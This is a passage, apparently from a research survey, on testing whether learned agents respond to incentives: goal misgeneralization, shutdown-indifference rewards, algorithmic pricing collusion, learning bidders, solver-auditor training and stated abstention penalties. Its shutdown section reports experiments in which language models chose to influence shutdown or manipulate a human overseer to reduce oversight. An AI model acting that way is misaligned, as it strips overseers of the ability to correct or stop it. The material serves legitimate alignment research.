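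More varied training helps, but some tasks need more variation than others. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near one corner of a maze, the agents kept using location as a cue until the cheese's possible positions covered quite a large region.

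Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee for training that concentrates on the situations where the agent's regret is highest. If a policy can observe its situation and has an expected regret of at most ε in every available situation, its expected regret is also at most ε under any new mixture of those situations. As with any limit on regret, we can infer little from this about the agent's honesty near the threshold.

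The guarantee covers only situations that training could have selected, and it requires accurate rewards in all of them. A designer who wants reliable agents should therefore let training use every combination of penalty and detection rate, but testing how agents handle new combinations requires keeping some out of training.

### Changing the penalty for a frozen policy

A frozen-policy test requires that the agent observe both the penalty and the detection rate, and that the two vary independently during training. If high penalties always came with high detection rates, an agent could do well by following either one alone. The test should use values or combinations that the agent did not meet in training.

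The weights must stay fixed during the test, since an agent that keeps training could learn the new incentive from its rewards. A frozen policy without memory responds only to the penalty it observes, so it will react the same way to a change in the displayed penalty whether or not the real penalty changes, and it will not react to a real change that is not displayed. The test therefore measures how the agent responds to information about the incentive. Similar tests state a penalty in a language model's prompt or force a pricing algorithm's rival to cut its price.

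In one design for the reporting game, each training round has a penalty between 0 and 10 and a detection rate between 0.2 and 1. The penalty applies to misreports in 90% of rounds and to honest reports in the rest, and the agent observes which kind of report is penalised. No training round combines a penalty between 7 and 9 with a detection rate below 0.6. The agent therefore sees penalties near 8 and detection rates near 0.25, but never in the same round.

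Misreporting has a higher expected reward than honesty in about 63% of these rounds, so training would probably eliminate an agent that is always honest. Simple rules that use only one of the two numbers are more likely to survive. The best rule based on penalty size alone is to report honestly when the penalty is above about 6, and the best rule based on detection rate alone is to report honestly when the rate is above about 0.75.

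| Test situation | Always honest | Avoids penalties | Follows penalty size | Follows detection rate | Maximises payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Π = 4, detection 1 | Honest | Honest | Misreports | Honest | Honest |
| Π = 8, detection 0.5 | Honest | Honest | Honest | Misreports | Honest |
| Π = 2, detection 1 | Honest | Honest | Misreports | Honest | Misreports |
| Π = 8, detection 0.25 | Honest | Honest | Honest | Misreports | Misreports |
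| Π = 8, detection 0.5, on honest reports | Honest | Misreports | Honest | Misreports | Misreports |

Each type gives a different pattern of reports. The expected penalty is 4 in the first two situations and 2 in the next two, so a payoff maximiser should treat the members of each pair alike, although their penalties and detection probabilities are very different. Using both pairs matters because simple rules can have other cut-offs. An agent that was honest whenever detection exceeded 0.4 would match the payoff maximiser in both situations with Π = 8, but would stay honest at Π = 2 with certain detection, where the payoff maximiser would misreport.

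A pass shows that the agent combines penalty and detection rate correctly within roughly the range it trained on. The agent may not have learned to multiply them, because a network can approximate the correct boundary from nearby examples. The experimenter could add a harder test at Π = 20 with a detection rate of 0.1, where the expected penalty is again 2 but both numbers lie outside the training range. If the agent failed this test, the claim would be limited to the training range, but the other results would still stand.

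### Rewards designed for indifference to shutdown

One series of experiments has tested a designed incentive both in the environments agents trained in and in new ones. The incentive is meant to stop AI agents from resisting shutdown by making them indifferent to how long they run. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that an agent with no preference for running longer has one less reason to resist shutdown.

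Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward for this purpose. The agent moves around a small grid collecting coins, and it can press a button that delays shutdown. The designers want it to choose between a short and a long run at random, then collect as much as it can in the time available. The agent plays the same grid many times in a row, and in run i it receives the following reward for a coin of value c:

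λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here n is how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length in the series, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most coins it could collect in a run of this length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two possible lengths, an agent that has chosen two long runs gets 0.9 times the normal reward if its third run is long and 1.11 times if it is short. The agent cannot observe its earlier choices, so it cannot alternate on purpose. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy chooses each length equally often and collects as many coins as possible at each length.

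They trained ten agents with this reward and ten with an ordinary one, using a simple policy-gradient method that stores a separate entry for each situation instead of a neural network. They measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 when it chooses two lengths equally often and 0 when it always chooses the same one. Average neutrality was 0.99 with the new reward and 0.20 with the ordinary one. Usefulness, the share of available coins that agents collected given the length of their run, was 0.90 with the new reward and 0.94 with the ordinary one.

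Thornley and colleagues also ran a kind of retraining test, in which they removed the division by m and varied one coin's value from 0.01 to 100 while the other stayed at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the varied coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. This result is weaker than it may seem, because an agent that chooses one length 89% of the time still has a neutrality of 0.5.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved to neural networks and held-out grids. They trained agents on 976 grids, chose their settings using another 96, and used the 200 test grids only once. No test grid was a rotation or reflection of a training grid. The table gives averages over five seeds, after 100 million training steps with PPO or a related method, A2C.

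| Agents | Usefulness on test grids | Neutrality on test grids |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The results varied little between seeds, so they are good evidence that the behaviour carries over to new grids. But an average neutrality of 0.75 could mean that agents choose one length about 79% of the time on every grid, or that they choose evenly on three quarters of the grids and always choose the same length on the rest. These outcomes have very different implications for safety. The experiment also changed the grids but kept the same reward rule, so it did not test whether frozen agents respond to a new incentive.

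It is harder to tell whether such agents would give something up to avoid shutdown. Cullen and colleagues trained a small language model with the new reward and gave it 100 prompts in which it could reduce oversight by influencing a human overseer. It did so 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a model trained on an ordinary reward. However, a model that had only learned to choose at random would do so about 50% of the time, so the drop does not show that the model was unwilling to give anything up.

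A later version of the work, *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, describes a better test with two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models were trained on choices whose outcomes were certain, then given 500 prompts in which they could change the probability of an early shutdown. Changing it always raised the expected score but lowered the score for each possible run length.

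For example, suppose a model that leaves shutdown alone has an even chance of scoring 4 in a short run or 10 in a long one, for an average of 7. If it influences shutdown, it scores 3 in a short run or 9 in a long one, but the chance of a long run rises to 90%, so its average is 8.4. A model that maximises its expected score would influence shutdown. A model that treats the length of its run as outside its control would not, because influencing shutdown lowers the score by 1 at either length.

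Across five seeds, training with the new reward cut Qwen's average probability of influencing shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Both final figures are well below one half, so random choice cannot explain them. But the comparison was with the original models, not with copies trained on similar prompts under another reward. A placebo reward, such as one based on the answer's position in the list, would show how much of the change comes from the extra training alone.

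Three sets of control prompts worked more like placebos. They covered cases where influencing shutdown improved the score at each length, carried no penalty, or was worse in every respect. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown in the first case, was nearly indifferent in the second and weakly avoided it in the third, as the theory predicts. Llama was reluctant even in the first case, and seems to have learned something closer to "leave shutdown alone". The two models looked alike on the main test, and more prompts of that kind would not have revealed this difference.

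### Inferring incentives from behaviour

An experimenter can try to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour instead of testing a few named explanations. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal. The main difficulty is that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues draw on Amin and Singh's 2016 distinction between two reasons why behaviour may not identify an agent's reward function. Some reward functions are equivalent. For example, doubling every reward never changes which policy is best, so no experiment can detect it. Others would lead to different behaviour, but not in the situations the experimenter has observed. Testing the agent in new situations can distinguish these, which is why inference from behaviour also depends on changing the incentive.

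Suppose an agent's preference for honesty is

w × (expected penalty) + h − gain,

where w is how much it cares about penalties and h is the value it puts on honesty itself. Always being honest at Π = 5 shows only that 4w + h is greater than 3. An agent with w = 1 and h = 0 fits, and so does one with w = 0 and h = 4. If the agent misreports at Π = 2, then 1.6w + h must be less than 3, which rules out the agent that cares only about honesty.

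Random choice is more informative because it shows how strongly the agent prefers one action, but it also adds an unknown, the agent's degree of randomness. The two agents in the table follow the logit formula from the discussion of entropy.

| | Honest reports with w = 1, h = 0, randomness 1 | Honest reports with w = 0.5, h = 1.5, randomness 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 3, Π = 5 | 73% | 73% |
| Gain 3, Π = 2 | 20% | 20% |
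| Gain 6, Π = 5 | 12% | 0.7% |

With a gain of 3, these agents behave identically at every penalty and detection rate, even though one of them gives penalties half the usual weight and places some value on honesty. No amount of data from those conditions would distinguish them, but changing the gain does. A frozen-policy test meant to measure an agent's values should therefore vary the gain as well as the penalty.

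An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, try to recover the mechanism instead of the agents' values. Their method uses records of the agents' actions while they were still learning, but not of their payoffs. It starts with a guess at the mechanism, a neural network that turns everyone's actions into payoffs. For each recorded round, it calculates what each agent would have earned from each available action, given what the others did. A model of learning then uses these payoffs to predict the agents' next actions. The method adjusts the guessed mechanism until the predictions fit the records as well as possible.

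Records of learning can be more informative than final behaviour, because agents that have settled on honesty no longer show how strongly they prefer it. An and Du prove that if agents follow the logit formula with a known degree of randomness, their choice probabilities determine the differences between payoffs. In the reporting game, if an agent with randomness 1 is honest 73% of the time, its payoff from honesty is higher by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Its choices don't determine the level of the payoffs, since adding 10 to both would not change how it chooses. If the degree of randomness is unknown, the differences can be determined only up to a common scale.

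An and Du tested DIML on simulated learners. In a game with four agents and five actions, where a randomly generated network set the payoffs, it recovered payoff differences more accurately than a method that estimated a separate payoff for every combination of actions. In games about congestion and public goods, a method that was given the form of the payoff rule did better than DIML. DIML also recovered payoff differences accurately in games with up to 300 agents, although its predictions of their joint behaviour became worse as the games grew. When An and Du gave it the wrong settings for the learners, its predictions for new conditions became much worse. They note that DIML can fail if the agents explore too little.

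A designer could use DIML to check the training code. Applied to runs at Π = 2 and Π = 5, it should recover margins of about −1.4 and 1. Shao and Shimizu did not report how much agents could gain by lying in the energy auction, but DIML might have been able to estimate this from records of the training runs. However, DIML assumes that agents respond to payoffs, so it cannot test whether they do. If an agent got stuck misreporting at Π = 5, DIML could wrongly estimate that misreporting had the higher payoff. Even a correct estimate only describes the payoffs that shaped the agent during training, and a frozen agent may not respond when those payoffs change.

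### Looking inside the network

Behavioural tests cover only a limited number of situations, so it would help to read an agent's goal directly from its network. Langosco and colleagues tried something like this with their CoinRun agents. They recorded how much future reward the critic predicted for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. This supports the conclusion from behaviour that the agents had not learned to value the coin.

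The experiment with the passable wall shows that the critic's predictions aren't enough to identify the agent's goal. The critic predicted the most reward just before the wall, so an experimenter who inferred the goal from its predictions would have expected the agent to stop at the wall or come back to it. The agent always carried on. The critic and the policy had learned different things, and only the policy chooses actions.

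Examining the policy network itself is therefore better. In the reporting game, an experimenter could train a probe, a simple model that estimates the expected penalty from the activity of the policy's hidden units. The experimenter should measure the probe's accuracy on new combinations of penalty and detection rate, and compare it with the accuracy of a probe on an untrained network. The comparison matters because the network receives both numbers as inputs, and even a wide layer with random weights may allow a fairly good estimate of their product.

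A probe may accurately read an estimate of the expected penalty that the policy does not use. To test whether the policy uses it, the experimenter can edit the hidden activity while the agent observes Π = 4 and certain detection, so that the probe reads an expected penalty of 2 instead of 4. If the agent switches from honesty to misreporting, its choice depends on what the edit changed. Edits of the same size in random directions should have much less effect. If they also make the agent misreport, the original edit may have changed its choice only by disrupting the network.

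Successful edits would support the representation claim and could explain why an agent passes a frozen-policy test, but they would not show that it maximises payoff. An agent that compares the expected penalty with the gain would respond to the edit, but so would one that reports honestly whenever the expected penalty exceeds 3, regardless of the gain. To tell these agents apart, the experimenter could train them with varying gains, then raise the gain to 6 at Π = 5, with a detection rate of 0.8. Only the agent that compares the expected penalty with the gain would start to misreport.

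## Pricing and bidding algorithms: disputed readings of learned behaviour

Since 2020, economists have disagreed about whether simulated sellers that learn to charge high prices also learn to punish rivals who undercut them. As in the energy auction, the learned behaviour resembles what a theory predicts but may have another cause. The pricing dispute is better documented because several groups have tested the same small market in different ways.

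In the theory of repeated games, two sellers can keep prices high without any agreement if each would respond to a price cut by lowering its own price for a while. A seller that undercuts then gains briefly but loses for longer. Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that depend on such a threat. Prices can also stay high because neither seller has discovered that undercutting is profitable, in which case better learning should lower prices.

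### Q-learning sellers and the forced price cut

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two sellers of similar products that cost 1 per unit to supply. If the sellers competed only once, both would charge about 1.47 in equilibrium. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.925 for each. In each period, the sellers see both prices from the previous period and each choose one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97.

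Each seller uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of how much profit each price will eventually bring in each situation. With 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 prices to choose from, the table has 3,375 entries. After each period, the seller updates only the entry for the price it charged:

new estimate = (1 − learning rate) × old estimate + learning rate × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation).

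The discount factor on later profits is 0.95. The sellers start by choosing prices at random, then increasingly choose the price with the highest estimate.

Calvano and colleagues tested every combination of 100 learning rates and 100 speeds at which random exploration fades, running 1,000 sessions for each. A session normally ended once neither seller's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, the average gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination, so the result did not depend on a particular choice of these settings.

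Calvano and colleagues then checked whether the sellers were failing to optimise. In a representative setting with an average gain of 85%, both sellers were playing a best response in about half of the sessions, at least in the situations they reached. The average loss from not doing so was only 0.2%. When they trained sellers that discounted future profits more heavily, the gain fell to 16% at a discount factor of 0.35. Rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available one could account for a gain of up to 12%. Theory predicts this fall, since a threat of lower future profits cannot deter a seller that gives them no weight. However, as they acknowledge, changing the discount factor also changes how quickly Q-learning updates its estimates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the incentive.

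Their best-known experiment is a forced-deviation test. After training, they made one seller undercut its rival for one period, at the price that would earn it the most in that period. Both sellers then went back to their learned policies. The rival cut its price in the next period, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the seller that undercut its rival lost more during the price war than it had gained.

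When both sellers had been charging 1.78, the rival responded to a forced price cut by dropping to about 1.54, whether the cut was large or small. After a small cut, prices therefore fell further before recovering. Calvano and colleagues argue that this would be hard to explain as a simple drift back to the system's resting point, but makes sense as punishment.

### High prices without punishment

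In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) found high prices in a market where punishment could not deter sellers, because the sellers gave no weight to future profits. The sellers offered identical products that cost 2, and customers bought from the cheaper seller and would pay up to 10. When each seller's Q-learning algorithm updated only its estimate for the price it charged, prices settled well above cost. Prices quickly fell to just above 2 when sellers also calculated what every other price would have earned, which Asker and colleagues call synchronous updating.

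Suppose a seller once charged 7 when its rival was charging 5, and sold nothing, so it lowered its estimate for that price. Later, both sellers charge 8 and split the market, earning 3 each if total sales are 1. Charging 7 would now earn 5, but the seller doesn't try it because its old estimate is still low. A seller with synchronous updating would calculate that 7 earns 5 and undercut its rival.

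Extra random exploration reduced prices only a little in this market. Telling the algorithm that demand falls as price rises worked better, as it let the algorithm correct some estimates for prices it had not charged. In versions where sellers do value the future, synchronous updating can also lead to high prices, though lower than under ordinary Q-learning. Abada and Lambin (2020) similarly showed, using algorithms that buy, store and sell electricity, that behaviour resembling collusion could come from imperfect exploration instead of sophisticated strategy.

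Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023). They accept that learning algorithms sometimes reach high prices where collusion is impossible. They call this spurious collusion and attribute it to how the algorithms explore. The algorithms in Asker and colleagues' main experiment started with high estimates for every price and did not explore at random, whereas the sellers in the 2020 study explored at random for a long time. Calvano and colleagues still consider the 2020 result genuine collusion because those sellers responded to price cuts and charged less when they valued the future less.

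This is a reasonable defence against the claim that all high prices are mistakes, but it relies heavily on the forced price cut, which has its own problems.

### What the forced cut leaves open

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reduced the market to two prices, high and low, so that they could examine every possible strategy. They found a pair of strategies that passes the forced-cut test even though it is not an equilibrium. Seller A charges the low price only if, in the previous period, it charged the low price and B the high one. Seller B does so only if it charged the high price and A the low one. Otherwise, both charge the high price.

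| Period | Seller A | Seller B | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | High | High | 0.338 |
| Forced cut | Low | High | 0.368 |
| Next period | Low | Low | 0.223 |
| After that | High | High | 0.338 |

A gains 0.030 from cutting its price and then loses 0.115, so the cut seems to have been punished. But if B undercuts, A keeps charging the high price, so B could undercut forever and earn 9% more.

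This shows that the inference is invalid, but not that such pairs are common. Forcing B to cut its price would have exposed this pair immediately. The two sellers in the 2020 study were interchangeable, so if most pairs had been like this one, about half of the forced cuts would have gone unpunished, but fewer than 5% were profitable.

den Boer and colleagues also trained Q-learning sellers in the two-price market. Only about 43% of 1,000 runs ended in an equilibrium where a threat supports the high price, yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time. Many of the high prices must therefore have had another cause. The same may be true with 15 prices, although the two-price runs can't establish that.

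Epivent and Lambin forced a seller to raise its price and found that this also started a price war. This makes it harder to read the rival's response as retaliation against undercutting in particular, because a response meant to deter undercutting would be odd after a price rise. It would still be possible, since a strategy in a repeated game can respond to any departure from the usual prices.

### An audit of frozen sellers

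Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, ran these tests and several new ones on the same 1,024 pairs of trained sellers, with learning switched off. Their price index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, and the trained pairs averaged 0.67. Two sellers who both charge the price at 0.67 earn about 87% of the possible gain in profit, which is close to the 2020 result.

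| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one price cut | The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and the old pattern returned in 1,006 |
| Force one price rise | The rival cut its price in 960 pairs |
| Start from all 225 situations | 914 pairs always ended in the same pattern |
| Replace the learned tables with random ones | Prices still returned after 70% of forced changes |
| Pair sellers from different runs | The price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13 |
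| Compute each seller's best response | Average possible gain of 17.5% |

The test with random tables shows that a return to the old prices is weak evidence of a strategy. The sellers remember only the last two prices, so once their policies are frozen, their prices must eventually repeat, and many pairs of policies can end in only one repeating pattern. Calvano and colleagues had similarly reported in 2020 that 92% of sessions returned to their long-run prices from any starting point, and took this as a sign that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation.

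Random tables don't explain the whole response, though. After a forced cut, the rival's price fell on average from 1.775 to about 1.47, the competitive level. The average of the 15 available prices is about 1.70, so a random response would usually have been a much smaller drop. Training must have taught the sellers to charge low prices in unfamiliar situations, and as a result a one-period cut lost money in 92% of pairs in the audit.

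Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from different runs and conclude that coordination belongs to the pair, not to either seller. This test doesn't show whether the original pairs relied on threats, because sellers that had learned real threats could also fail to coordinate with new partners. If one seller defended a price of 1.78 and the other 1.74, each would treat the other's normal price as a deviation and respond with a price war. The price index fell just as far when the sellers had previously settled on the same price, but they began from all 225 situations, and two real strategies might return to that price in different ways. The test does show that a seller's behaviour does not transfer to a new partner, which matters to anyone who wants to deploy one.

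Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested deterrence directly by freezing one seller's policy and computing the other's best response, the most profitable plan against that policy. Only 124 of 2,048 sellers were already playing a best response, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair. This seems to contradict the 2020 finding that about half of the sessions were in equilibrium.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier check considered only one-step changes, after which the seller returns to its learned policy. Their calculation allows the seller to keep deviating. Suppose a seller normally earns 10 a period, 13 when it undercuts and 8 during a price war. If its learned policy takes five periods to end the war, a single cut gains 3 and then loses 10 over the war. But if a better choice of prices could end the war after one period, the seller could alternate between 13 and 8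 and average 10.5. The learned policy would pass the one-step test even though another policy would earn more.

This may not be the full explanation. Calvano and colleagues describe their check as a comparison with the best response to the rival's strategy, which sounds like the complete calculation. The audit also trained its sellers differently, for a fixed two million steps with regular restarts. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the average gain fell to 10.4%. Running both checks on the same large set of sellers would settle the question.

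So far, the evidence suggests that the sellers' reactions deter a simple price cut but often not a well-planned series of them. The forced cut is a useful first test, but prices would recover afterwards under both explanations. Forcing a frozen agent to misreport once in the reporting game would be similarly uninformative, because an agent that follows the payoffs and one that is honest by habit would both report honestly in the next round.

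### Other settings, neural networks and language models

The high prices also depend on the settings. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of available prices from 15 to 100 without training for longer, the price index fell to 0.24, or about 37% of the possible profit gain, but Calvano and colleagues had found a gain of 70% with 100 prices. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes work in which Q-learning sellers did not collude if they kept exploring enough. It also finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) establishes theoretical conditions under which Q-learning sellers lock in high prices once experimentation ends.

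Sellers with neural networks can also reach high prices. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) reports this for PPO and for deep Q-networks, which replace Q-learning's table with a neural network. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* reviews several such studies. In one of them, by Frick (2026), sellers choose from a continuous range of prices and reach high ones after much less training than standard Q-learning needs. Some of the studies also forced price cuts and observed lower prices afterwards. That evidence has the weakness described earlier unless the experimenters also force price rises and search for profitable plans.

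The argument that frozen sellers must eventually repeat themselves does not carry over directly to neural networks with continuous prices, because the number of situations is no longer small and finite. It is therefore still an open question whether such sellers learn real threats. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) nevertheless starts from the original reading, treating the learned policies as an implicit system of punishments, and proposes a way to detect and dismantle that system. If high prices persist because sellers never discover profitable deviations, a method that targets threats may miss the cause.

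Language models can set high prices without training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices in a similar simulated market. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. The analysis pointed to concern about price wars as one cause. A language model may already know about price wars from its training text, so incomplete learning in the simulated market is a less natural explanation for its high prices than for those of Q-learning. But an experimenter who finds high prices under one set of instructions should try others before attributing the prices to the market's incentives.

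### Bidders that learn in auctions

Learning can also produce auction prices that differ from those predicted by theory. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), Banchio and Skrzypacz trained Q-learning bidders in repeated first-price and second-price auctions. Bidders in the first-price auction often settled on bids well below their values, while those in the second-price auction did not.

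Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the difference to how much a bidder gains by narrowly outbidding its rival. Suppose the item is worth 1 to a bidder and the rival bids 0.30. In a first-price auction with steps of 0.05, the best reply is 0.35, which earns 0.65. Bidding 0.90 would also win but earn only 0.10. The bidders therefore have a reason to stay close to each other's low bids, which helps them return to low bids after a period of experimentation. In a second-price auction, bids of 0.35 and 0.90 both earn 0.70, so the winner has no reason to keep its bid low.

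They then told bidders in the first-price auction the lowest bid that would have won, and bidding became more competitive. With this information, a bidder can work out what other bids would have earned, much like the sellers with synchronous updating. This kind of experiment is particularly useful because it changes what the agents can learn but not the payoffs for each combination of bids, so the payoffs alone cannot explain a change in behaviour.

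Learning agents may not bid their values, even in a second-price auction. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2022), Kolumbus and Nisan studied repeated auctions in which each user tells a software agent what an item is worth to them, and the agent bids on their behalf. The agents use algorithms whose average payoff approaches that of the best single bid in hindsight. Kolumbus and Nisan showed that users can gain by lying to their own agents in a second-price auction, whereas telling the agent the truth is a dominant strategy in a first-price auction.

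The reason is that an agent that keeps losing has little to learn from. Suppose Ana values the item at 10 and Ben values it at 7, and both tell their agents the truth. Once Ana's agent always bids above 7, Ben's agent earns 0 whether it bids 2 or 7, so it never learns to prefer 7. If Ben instead claims a value of 20, his agent may learn to bid above 10 every time, and Ana's agent stops learning instead. If her agent's bids end up spread evenly between 0 and 10, Ben pays 5 on average for an item worth 7 to him, and gains 2 a round. If Ana's agent had bid 10, the theoretically optimal bid, Ben would have lost 3 a round by lying.

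A seller using Q-learning might also gain by switching to a different algorithm. Den Boer and colleagues paired a Q-learning seller with one that used Exp3, a standard regret-minimising algorithm. With a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learning sellers earned about 0.49 each, on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 the monopoly profit. When one seller switched to Exp3, it earned 0.62 and its rival earned 0.26. So even if neither seller could improve its trained policy against the other's, it might not be an equilibrium for both to choose Q-learning.

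A proof of truthful bidding may therefore not cover what people tell their agents. In the energy market, a household could give its bidding software a false value for electricity, and the software could then bid exactly as instructed. An experimenter could test for this by retraining the agents with one household's stated value changed and calculating that household's profit using its true value.

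## Language models under designed rewards and stated penalties

An experimenter can tell a language model about a penalty in one sentence and see whether its behaviour changes, without retraining it. Frozen-policy tests therefore take little compute.

Language models also start with habits. A new network in the reporting game is honest roughly 50% of the time at first, but a language model has already learned from large amounts of text, and usually from further training as a chatbot, how people answer questions and when they admit ignorance. Those habits may affect its behaviour under a penalty more than the penalty does, so the experimenter should first measure the model's behaviour on the same prompts without a penalty.

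Retraining a language model takes a lot of compute. Agarwal and colleagues trained language models as solvers and auditors under several reward schemes. Each run took 12,000 optimiser steps, and they had enough compute for only one run per scheme, far fewer than the 59 needed to show a failure rate below 5%.

### An auditor that also responds to rewards

Unlike the inspector in the reporting game, the auditor learns from its own rewards. It earns a reward for catching a bad answer, pays a cost for each audit, and pays more if the answer turns out to be good. If the solver behaves well with probability q, an audit is worthwhile when

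(1 − q) × catch reward − q × false-alarm cost − audit cost > 0.

In equilibrium, each side makes the other indifferent between its options. The solver's rewards therefore determine how often the auditor checks, and the auditor's rewards determine how often the solver behaves well. The table shows what this implies when the solver gains 3 from misbehaving.

| Rewards | Solver behaves well | Auditor checks |
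|---|---|---|
| Penalty 5, catch reward 2, false-alarm cost 1, audit cost 0.5 | 50% | 60% |
| Penalty raised to 10 | 50% | 30% |
| Penalty 5, catch reward raised to 5 | 75% | 60% |

Paying the auditor more for each catch improves the solver's behaviour, but doubling the penalty does not, because the auditor responds by checking half as often.

Learning agents may never reach this equilibrium. When the solver misbehaves, the auditor learns to check more. The solver then learns to behave, the auditor finds little to catch and checks less, and misbehaving again earns the solver more than behaving. The designer would prefer a well-behaved solver and few audits. That outcome is not an equilibrium, because a solver that nobody audits gains 3 by misbehaving. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training to hold the agents near the outcome the designer wants.

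The experiment used programming problems and two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model. One copy, the solver, wrote code or abstained. The other, the auditor, read the code and either wrote one test intended to make it fail or let it pass. After each of 80 rounds of training, a controller measured the results on held-out problems and chose the next round's rewards from eight sets. It favoured sets that had recently worked well but kept trying the others. It measured success by scoring 1 for correct code that the auditor left alone, 0.5 for a bug the auditor caught, 0.1 for abstaining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a bug the auditor missed.

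| Training method | Wrong code as a share of all samples |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |
| Both trained, fixed reward for correctness | 60.8% |
| Both trained, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Both trained, adaptive rewards | 28.6% |

Agarwal and colleagues report a 52% reduction in coding hallucinations, based on the last two rows. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate coding benchmark, the share of wrong code was 56.75% with adaptive rewards and 84% with the fixed reward for correctness, a reduction of 32%.

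This measure counts wrong code as a share of all samples, so a solver can lower it just by abstaining. On LiveCodeBench, the solver with the fixed reward solved at most 16% of the problems. The adaptively trained solver solved fewer, so it must have abstained or failed to finish on more than 27% of them. The code it did submit was more often correct, so its abstentions were not random. But by the designer's measure of success, it did worse on LiveCodeBench than the original model.

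The confidence intervals describe variation between problems, not between training runs. Chance differences between runs would have to be very large to produce the gap of 31 percentage points on the held-out problems. It is less clear that the improvement came from changing the rewards during training. The main comparison included only one of the controller's eight reward sets as a fixed alternative, and another might have done as well as the adaptive scheme. Training one solver under each fixed set would test this.

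When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone and rewarded it for abstaining, it ended up abstaining on almost every problem. The designer's values suggest how this can happen. If the reward is 1 for correct code, −1 for wrong code and 0.1 for abstaining, submitting code has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the code has more than a 55% chance of being correct. Before training, at most 38% of samples were correct, so a solver that could not tell easy problems from hard ones would do best by always abstaining. It would do better to answer the easy ones if it could identify them, but once it abstains on nearly every problem, it gets little experience of what those answers would earn.

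These results are evidence about training under different rewards, so they fit the narrow sense in which Agarwal and colleagues use "incentivized". They do not show whether the trained solver would adjust if someone told it that wrong code now carried a heavier penalty, which would have to be tested with a stated penalty.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess partly because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being correct expects to earn

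p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at p = 0.7 | Expected score at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.0 | 0.5 |

A model that follows the rule answers both questions at t = 0.5 but declines the first at t = 0.9. (For t = 0.75, Kalai and colleagues print a cost of 2, but their formula gives 3. With a cost of 2, answering would pay above a confidence of two thirds.)

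This test is harder than changing Π in the reporting game because the experimenter usually can't observe p. A model that answers too many questions at t = 0.9 might be ignoring the penalty or might be overconfident. But if the model's confidence doesn't depend on the threshold, raising t should never make it answer a question it had declined at a lower t. The experimenter can check this without knowing the model's confidence.

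Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, ran this check with short factual questions on 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). The prompts used an equivalent rule in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns t. In half the conditions, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

| Average abstention rate | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
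|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the added line raised abstention by 71 percentage points. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 did not increase abstention in either row, although it makes the penalty for a wrong answer nine times as large. An experimenter who tried only t = 0.75 with the added line could easily have concluded that the models were responding to the penalty.

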